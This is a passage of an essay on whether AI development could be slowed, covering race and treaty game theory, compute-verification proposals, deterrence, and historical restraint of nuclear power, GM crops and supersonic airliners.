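Teams in this model choose once, cannot react to each other and cannot decide against building AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed or pause at any time. Safety research progresses steadily, but more slowly than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

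Suppose that racing raises both companies' profits by 10% a year, while slowing to the pace of safety research raises them by 5%. Both companies then do better by slowing down once racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. The threshold is this high because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. They race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

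Openness helps in this model because each company can respond to what it sees. If companies can hide their newest systems for a while, a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Openness has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice* because teams learn how close their rivals are but have no way to reward restraint.

### When holding back is in a country's own interest

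People who think a slowdown is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show when this is true. In their model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all human intellectual work, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated programme. The country that gets there first receives a payoff A and the other receives B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of losing control of the AI, of new weapons and of war.

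As a made-up example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%. If neither country is very worried about the risks, c might be 1. Each cell below gives Country 1's payoff, then Country 2's.

| Low fear (c = 1) | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5, although they could have had 6 if both had slowed down. Now suppose both become more afraid of losing control, and c rises to 4.

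| High fear (c = 4) | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that trusts its rival to hold back now does best by holding back too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The change happens when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating against a rival that doesn't, which is 2 in this example. Mutual acceleration also remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 2 by accelerating too and 0 by holding back. Greater fear never changes this in the RAND model, because a country bears c whether or not it joins the race. To hold back, a country needs some assurance about what its rival is doing.

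The fear does not have to be extreme. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has a similar model in which a country either builds superintelligence or doesn't. If disaster is D times as bad as victory is good, and the rival is not building, a country should refrain once the chance of disaster exceeds

1/(1 + D)

The threshold is 50% if D is 1, 10% if D is 9 and 1% if D is 99. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that leaders might hope for superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. They could then value victory nearly as much as they feared disaster, which would raise the threshold towards 50%.

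Repeated dealings can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, since each side can punish the other for cheating. But Abraham and colleagues note that AGI would end the game. In their repeated version, cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and slower progress brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating, so an agreement would come under the most strain when it mattered most. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

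Real rivals are also unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader with a laggard, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one scenario, where the winner takes everything, two evenly matched countries can sustain a mutual pause once disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but neither should pause alone until disaster is about nine times as bad. If one country is well ahead, with an 88% chance of winning when both pause, the paper's formulas imply that it should pause alone once disaster is about 1.4 times as bad. The laggard, however, should keep racing until disaster is 3.6 times as bad. Between 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing to catch up.

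These results probably understate the disadvantage of pausing. A country that pauses in this model can still win, so pausing resembles careful development more than a complete stop. The authors also expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more than two players. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

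An assurance game is much easier to play if each side can see what the other is doing. Most proposals for verification focus on computing power, because the most capable AI needs a great deal of it and inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists two main options: controlling where the hardware goes and changing its design so that it helps with monitoring.

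*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty whose members would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. They would find existing chips, track new ones from the few factories able to make them, and check how the owners used them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Members would also monitor electricity use, protect whistleblowers and rely on their intelligence services. They would impose export controls and sanctions on countries that refused to join, and if necessary disrupt those countries' projects.

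The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its proposal, known as Plan A, would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did so. This is conceivable because the chip industry is concentrated. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the relevant companies are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. The two governments could order these companies to sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and governments could use sales records to find many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that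 governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

The missing 1.5% may become a serious problem. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given task each year, then after six years the missing chips could do about as much as all of today's chips together. The treaty proposal would therefore restrict some research, but inspectors would have trouble finding research into algorithms because it needs far less equipment than a large data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists other weaknesses. Developers might spread training over many sites, governments might disagree about what counts as an AI chip, and very capable AI might defeat the monitoring.

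A limit on growth would be easier to check than a limit on superintelligence. An economy growing at 30% a year would have to build power stations, factories and mines so fast that satellite images would almost certainly show it, while a secret AI project might need only one building. Limits on specific uses of AI could be even harder to check. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that workable approaches exist for some agreements, but that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

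Even with good verification, the two sides would still have much to disagree about. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. This seems the most serious objection to Plan A, because better inspections would not resolve it.

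A country could also sign a slowdown agreement and then cheat by running a secret project. The AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10% chance of success in its scenario and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, since slowing America down could be a goal in itself. That objection has some merit, although China would also have to slow the projects it runs openly.

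### Threats between rivals

States may restrain each other by threat as well as by treaty. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from the claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed rival would then have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Rivals would steal the work and keep up if their spies could get in, and secrecy tight enough to keep spies out would give rivals more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the great powers would be safer if they all held back.

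Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to support cooperation between the United States and China by letting each threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. Under Plan A, as described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would give its rival a kill switch for its new data centres, or build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This is meant to let either country destroy the other's new computing power without starting a world war if the agreement collapsed.

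Each government has to judge how close its rival is to superintelligence and how much that rival will tolerate, and a mistake in either direction could lead to war. A country that expects an attack may also bury or scatter its data centres, which would make inspections harder.

Deterrence is weaker against fast growth than against superintelligence. Few governments would risk nuclear war because a rival's economy had grown by 30% in a year, even if ten more years at that rate would make the rival overwhelmingly powerful. They would be more likely to use tariffs and embargoes, which work best on small countries that depend on trade.

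### Slowing down from far ahead

A country with a large enough lead could slow down without any other country's agreement. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can choose complete safety if its lead is at least e, the level of enmity between teams. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader runs ahead until the risk is no longer worth it, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The pause is fairly short if the rival is close, since a country one year ahead of a rival that keeps going can stop for about a year.

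A country would need lasting dominance to impose a lasting cap. Forethought describes how this might happen. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. They could extend their export controls and deny advanced AI to authoritarian countries, which would fall further behind. China and its allies might do the same if China led.

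A bloc that produced 99% of world output could largely determine the growth rate of GWP on its own, but it would probably have to grow explosively to reach that share. If a bloc started with half of world output and grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, it would need about 20 years to reach 99%. Its economy would by then be 190 times as large, so most of the growth that a slowdown was meant to prevent would already have happened. Military superiority or control of the chip supply might let a bloc dominate sooner, with less growth.

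Such a bloc would also be dangerous to its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence, whether they ran a company, a government project or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, making a coup much more likely to succeed. Forethought adds that keeping technology from spreading would mean blocking exports that companies were eager to make. A democracy with competing companies might not manage this, but a small group that had seized power could use obedient AI to run the government and enforce the ban. The group could then hold down growth for everyone else without consulting them.

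Plan A would instead let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no project had an overwhelming lead. This would make a takeover by one group less likely, but it would also create the close contest that *Racing to the Precipice* describes as most dangerous. If the inspections failed, no country would be far enough ahead to slow down safely alone.

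## Nuclear power, modified crops and supersonic flight: three case studies

In models of races and treaties, governments choose the option with the highest payoff. Historically, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners all promised large gains and had powerful backers, but many people disliked them. In each case, some rich democracies held back while other countries went ahead.

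### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000. The country ended up with about 100, which supply roughly a fifth of its electricity. The number stayed that low because reactors became so expensive that electricity companies no longer wanted them, not because anyone voted to stop building them.

Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that builders needed 40 to 60 months for the American plants they finished in the 1960s, but routinely needed 150 to 200 months for reactors of the same types by the late 1970s. The overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant excluding interest, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000. Van Doren reports in *Nuclear Power* that American plant costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled,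 whereas in most industries costs fall as companies gain experience.

Opponents feared accidents, radiation, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Local groups and environmental organisations fought plants in licensing hearings and in court. In 1971 a federal court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to examine each plant's environmental effects properly. The commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also kept adding safety requirements, often for plants already half built, so builders had to redo finished work. In 1976 California banned new plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of the waste permanently, which it still doesn't have.

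Researchers disagree about how much of the cost increase came from regulation. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, blamed regulation for most of it. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he estimated that stricter rules had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. By his account, a plant designed in the late 1970s needed 41% more steel and 50% more piping than one designed a few years earlier.

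More recent studies attribute less of the cost increase to materials. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) uses five decades of data to break down plant costs. It finds that "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. A review by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the study as finding that indirect costs, largely the pay of engineers and managers, made up 72% of the increase. According to the review, most observers attribute these costs to the growing number of rules from the late 1960s.

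But extra engineers don't prove that regulation was to blame. Rules create paperwork and redesign, but a badly run building site also needs more supervisors. In his summary of the 2020 study, Van Doren identifies falling productivity as the main problem, with crews installing less material per hour of work. The two explanations also overlap, because crews install nothing while they wait for an inspector or a revised drawing. Regulation's share probably can't be measured precisely.

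Comparing countries helps, since reactor physics is the same everywhere. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much less in many other countries, and fell in some places and periods, with South Korea the best-known example. The study concludes that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

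Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study uses overnight costs, which leave out interest, ignores problems with the French data, and includes early experimental reactors, which can make later ones look cheap by comparison. Interest matters a lot for slow projects. At a rate of 7%, with the money spent evenly, it adds about 19% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 67% to the cost of one that takes 14. But including interest makes the American record look worse, since American plants were among the slowest to build. The gap between the United States and South Korea is hard to explain without some difference in rules, management or both.

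Other economic changes hurt the industry. American demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew less than half as fast. Interest rates rose too. Utilities placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Orders for new American reactors had dried up before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* nonetheless attributes the end of construction to the accident. Costs soared afterwards for the plants then being built, about a third of the American fleet. The American halt was therefore partly a bottleneck (weak demand and expensive credit) and partly a choice, made through hundreds of separate safety rules whose combined effect nobody had decided on.

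France took the opposite course, responding to the oil crisis with a government programme to build dozens of reactors of a few standard designs, all for one state-owned utility. Within about 15 years the reactors supplied roughly three-quarters of French electricity. South Korea followed in the 1980s, and by 2025 China was building nearly half of the reactors under construction worldwide. France later stopped building reactors for so long that it lost much of its skill at building them. Its next reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy, took 17 years and cost about four times the original budget.

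Germany explicitly decided to give up nuclear power. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision a few months later, after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and the last three in April 2023, during an energy crisis caused by the loss of Russian gas.

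Germany's reactors were already built and cheap to run, so ordinary economics doesn't explain why it closed them. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and most of the cost was the value of lives lost to air pollution. They concluded that the closures could be worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents. German voters may also have cared about things that this kind of calculation leaves out, such as leaving radioactive waste to their descendants.

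Estimates of what the world lost by building too few reactors vary widely. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that the reactors in operation prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Peter Lang (2017) estimated that more nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. Lang assumed that the rapid construction and falling costs of the 1960s would have continued for half a century, so his figure is best treated as an upper limit.

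Nuclear power is coming back, partly because AI companies want electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050, and Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law the same month. New plants will take a long time to build. The two most recent American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started operating about seven years late and cost more than twice their budget.

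### Genetically modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory. In the mid-1990s companies began selling soybeans that survive weedkiller, and maize and cotton that make their own insecticide. The companies promised bigger harvests, less spraying and, later, more nutritious crops.

Many Europeans did not want genetically modified (GM) crops. Environmental groups warned that the new genes might spread to wild plants or harm people's health, and small farmers feared depending on a few large seed companies. Trust in food regulators was also low because in 1996, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Shoppers had little to gain, since the first GM crops saved farmers money but tasted the same. European supermarkets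 soon removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed this pause. Each approval needed support from national governments, and in June 1999 five of them (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had run a moratorium in practice and caused undue delay. The EU had ended the moratorium two years earlier by approving a type of sweetcorn for import.

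Farmers elsewhere kept planting more GM crops. The total area grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, with more than 90% of it in the United States, Argentina, Canada and Brazil. By 2004, 85% of American soybeans were GM.

EU farmers grew few GM crops even after the moratorium ended. The only one they still grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is harmful, and more than half of them have done so. Yet the EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, most of it GM, to feed its pigs, chickens and cattle. A country that restricted AI at home could likewise buy goods and services that foreign AI had made more cheaply, and its restrictions would then do less to slow the world economy.

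The size of European farmers' losses is uncertain. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average and farmers' profits by 68%, while cutting pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in poor countries, where farmers have fewer other ways to control pests. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that GM food was more dangerous to eat than other food, but also no sign that GM crops had sped up the long-run growth of American yields. Park and colleagues (2011) estimated that EU farmers were forgoing between €443 million and €929 million a year, which is a lot of money for maize growers but a tiny share of Europe's economy.

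The restrictions probably lasted because they cost little. If food prices rose, consumers hardly noticed, and EU farmers received subsidies and some protection from American competitors. The companies and scientists who lost most had few votes. Both economic interests and sincere fears favored the restrictions.

Golden Rice is a harder case, because the people who stood to gain were among the poorest in the world. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced it in 2000. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Greenpeace and other opponents said that vitamin pills and more varied diets were better remedies, and that the rice was a way to win acceptance for GM crops in general.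 In 2013 protesters tore up a trial field in the Philippines.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because Golden Rice was delayed by a decade. In their model, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, waiting has value because a mistake may be irreversible. Such a long wait would have made sense only if India's regulators had thought the rice would do at least $199 million of harm a year, and Wesseler and Zilberman saw little justification for that figure.

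The estimate assumes that the rice was ready soon after 2000, but it may not have been. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Stone and Glover (2017) blame much of the later delay on breeding problems, since some versions yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Regulation also slowed the breeding, because each field trial needed permits and protection. Some of the 1.4 million years were therefore lost to a deliberate slowdown and some to a bottleneck, but nobody has established how many were lost to each.

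In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow Golden Rice, lifting a restraint that had lasted two decades. Less than three years later, in April 2024, a court there restored the restraint by revoking the permit, saying that the government had not shown the rice to be safe.

Europe has meanwhile loosened its rules for gene editing, a newer technology that can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. Approval under those rules could take over ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). A large company can spread that sum over millions of hectares of maize, but a university improving lentils or plums could not, so the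 rules effectively banned small projects.

The European Parliament approved a law on gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. The Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) gives the law's aim as helping these plants reach the market while protecting health and the environment. The Lithuanian environment ministry's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026) describes the law's two categories. Plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding will be treated similarly to conventional crops. Other edited plants will face stricter rules, and national governments may ban their cultivation, as the biotechnology group ISAAA reports. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

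The law will apply from 2028. Inf'OGM (2026), a French group critical of GM crops, calls it the deregulation of the vast majority of new GM plants. The EU has therefore reversed its policy, about 28 years after the moratorium began, for the GM plants most like those produced by ordinary breeding. It has kept the old restrictions for the rest, including crops like Golden Rice, which carry genes from unrelated species.

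### Supersonic airliners

A supersonic airliner flies faster than sound, at more than about 1,050 km an hour at cruising height. In the 1960s almost everyone in aviation thought it was the obvious next step after the jet. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build the Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was working on its own supersonic airliner. On 4 June 1963 the airline Pan American revealed that it had taken options on six Concordes. President Kennedy announced an American programme the next day.

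In a February 1971 brochure, the Aerospace Industries Association predicted that American companies would sell 500 supersonic transports by 1990, for at least $20 billion, and that the work would employ 150,000 people. The association said that without an American model, the country would lose $22 billion in trade because both foreign and American airlines would buy from foreign manufacturers.

The programme had trouble from the start. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, describes government officials who seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature but saw no way out of the international competition. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used in his proposal, had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program". Companies agreed, and Bugos (1976) found in *The U.S.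 Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* that private industry never offered to finance the development alone. The government had planned to pay 75% of the cost and ended up paying 90%. Left to themselves, the airlines would probably have waited at least 10 to 15 years, because they had just spent billions on ordinary jets.

The most obvious problem was noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people below hear as an explosion along a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the programme, subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. On average, each boom suddenly raised the air pressure by 1.3 pounds per square foot (psf). By the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. More than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had claimed compensation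 for broken windows and plaster.

The aircraft then got bigger and louder. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but had to abandon them because the machinery was too heavy. Its new design weighed more than twice Kennedy's target and would have made a boom of 2 psf while cruising and 3.5 psf while accelerating. Kennedy's original proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 psf to close-range thunder.

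William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, started the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from home in the evenings. The league had about 4,000 members. Shurcliff sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes, and many printed them. Other critics attacked the airport noise, the fuel use (about twice as much per seat as a Boeing 747) and the possible damage to the ozone layer. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, opposed the programme on economic grounds.

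President Nixon's own expert panels also advised against the supersonic transport, but he went ahead in 1969, saying he wanted America to keep leading the world in air transport. Congress had approved the money by wide margins for years, but once the programme became an issue in the 1970 elections, members could no longer quietly trade their votes on it. The House voted 215 to 204 against further funding in March 1971, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. The House voted 201 to 195 in May to revive the programme, but a week later the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove the money again, according to Voteview's records of congressional votes. By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it.

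The countries that carried on were no better off. The Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes, but only the state airlines of Britain and France bought any. The 1973 oil crisis made the aircraft very expensive to fly, and American airports were slow to let it land. *Concorde History* reports that the 16 production aircraft cost £654 million to build, on top of development costs, and brought in £278 million, and that the governments handed over the last unsold ones for a pound or a franc each. In Hansard (2003), the official record of the British Parliament, a minister put Britain's total public spending on Concorde at £1,062 million after receipts. British Airways made an operating profit on its fleet from 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASP's Cost to Soar Beyond SST*, but none of the revenue went towards repaying development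 costs.

Ordinary economics therefore explains most of the 1971 decision. Congress rejected an aircraft that would almost certainly have lost money, and the sales and jobs that the industry's brochure said would be lost were never available to anyone. The vote is still useful evidence about races, because fear of foreign competition had sustained the programme under three presidents, yet Congress stopped it while two rival aircraft were already flying. It could do so partly because falling behind in airliners, unlike in missiles, did not threaten anyone's safety.

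The ban on supersonic flight over land is a separate and more lasting restraint. In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency limited speed rather than noise because researchers at the time could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, and the technology for controlling booms was poor. The rule left open the possibility of quieter supersonic aircraft, but a company that wanted to develop one had to spend years and billions of dollars without knowing whether it could ever sell tickets from New York to Los Angeles.

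Nobody can say with much confidence what the ban cost. Concorde used so much fuel that it might have lost money on American domestic routes too. The larger loss may be better aircraft that nobody designed, and there is no good way to estimate their value.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by that December. The agency's proposal, published in July 2026, about seven months late, would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom at ground level stays below 0.11 psf, about a twelfth of what Oklahoma City experienced. Some aircraft could meet this limit by flying only slightly faster than sound and high enough for the warmer air below to bend the shock wave back upwards. The House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar aim in March 2026. Its sponsor said the bill would keep the country from falling behind "our foreign adversaries", according to AVweb's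 *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*. Kennedy and Nixon had made similar arguments.

The repeal is not finished. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that the FAA still has to write rules on take-off and landing noise, and that environmental groups are preparing to object. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reports that NASA's experimental X-59, whose long nose is meant to soften the boom, had made about 40 flights by late October. NASA had not yet flown it over towns to find out what residents think of the noise.

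### How much countries were willing to lose

Democracies have rejected technologies that experts, companies and presidents wanted. Germany closed working power stations, and the EU kept out crops that its own scientific advisers considered safe. But the sums they gave up were small compared with what an economy capable of explosive growth would lose by slowing down. The table compares the estimates above with the size of the economies concerned.

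| Restraint | Estimated yearly loss as a share of the economy |
|---|---|
| Germany's closure of reactors after Fukushima | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| EU limits on growing GM crops | Less than 0.01% |
| US cancellation of its supersonic airliner (the industry's forecast of lost trade) | About 0.16% |
| Growing at 3% when 30% is feasible, after one year | 26% |

Limiting nuclear power may have been a bigger loss for Americans, but they spend only about 2% of their national income on electricity, so even halving the price would have saved them only about 1% of that income. Voters might accept a loss a hundred times larger if they were frightened enough, but none of these cases shows whether they would.

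In each case, other countries went ahead with the technology, with very different results. France got clean electricity from its reactors, Argentina's farmers grew soybeans more cheaply, and Britain lost money on Concorde. None of these countries came to dominate its more cautious neighbours, because no single crop or power source changes a country's overall growth rate very much. Germany could therefore ignore French reactors, but it would not be able to ignore explosive growth in a neighbouring country.

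Legislators voted openly to phase out Germany's reactors and to stop funding the American supersonic airliner. The EU imposed its moratorium on modified crops by refusing to process applications, and American nuclear power declined because of court rulings, safety rules and cancelled orders. AI could be slowed in the same piecemeal way, even if no majority favoured slower growth itself. That kind of slowdown would be easier to start than a treaty, but much harder to direct at the intended target. American regulators wanted to make reactors safer, for example, but their rules also led to more pollution from coal.

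These restraints lasted for decades, far longer than the pauses of a few months or years that usually come out best in Bostrom's calculations. Governments began to relax them when the technology improved, when rivals seemed to be getting ahead or when demand returned. Relaxing a rule did not revive the industry at once, as the builders at Flamanville and Vogtle found. A pause in AI might be easier to undo, because companies could keep their software and chips and start again within weeks. That would reduce the losses from trying a pause, but it would also make the pause harder to maintain.

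## Comparing many technologies: what was stopped, what was not, and why

Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and supersonic flight are famous partly because people fought over them, so they may not be typical. Several researchers have collected more cases, mostly to find out whether anyone could slow AI.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses the strictest definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The group looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier writing. The resulting list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three cases that a researcher has investigated (nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials) and 11 plausible cases that nobody has investigated,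 such as fracking and using nuclear explosions in construction.

Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. No country has tried it on a large scale, and scientists and campaigners have stopped even small experiments. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe but oppose the experiments needed to find out.

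In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available over a month earlier. That could have prevented thousands of deaths and billions to trillions of dollars in economic losses. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

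At the upper end, either loss would be close to a tenth of a year's GWP, far more than Germany lost by closing its reactors. But probably no one in a position to act could have gained that much, which AI Impacts calls the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Pfizer would not have earned a trillion dollars by launching its vaccine a month earlier. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost, share the benefit with everyone else and probably be blamed for the next drought. Explosive growth would be more tempting, because AI companies can sell what they make and a country keeps most of its own output.

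The cases suggest how regulators can refuse something very valuable. People blame them for approving a harmful product, but rarely for blocking a good one. A drug company that defied a regulator would also lose its standing among doctors, which might hurt it more than a fine.

### Larger and looser collections

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), also of AI Impacts, gave a broader list of valuable technologies that people had drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. Its nine groups include medical research, recreational drugs and human reproduction. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

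Grace also pointed out that technologies can stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay is evidence that large benefits do not always attract quick investment, rather than evidence of deliberate restraint.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has compiled the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases, and rated each for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he describes delays and cancellations with varied causes. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The United States gave up a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit as a backup for radio communications.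 Maas warns in a later version of the essay, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, that many of the cases need further study.

For *The Futility of Prohibition*, the writer Kevin Kelly looked for every official ban that a nation, culture or religious group had imposed on a particular technology in the past 1,000 years. He found about 40.

| Collection | What counts as a case | Number |
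|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Someone gave up a large gain because of possible harm to others | 3 investigated, 11 plausible |
| Grace | Safety or ethical concerns drastically slowed a valuable technology | 9 groups |
| Maas | Delay or abandonment, for almost any reason | About 160 candidates |
| Kelly | An official large-scale ban in the past 1,000 years | About 40 |

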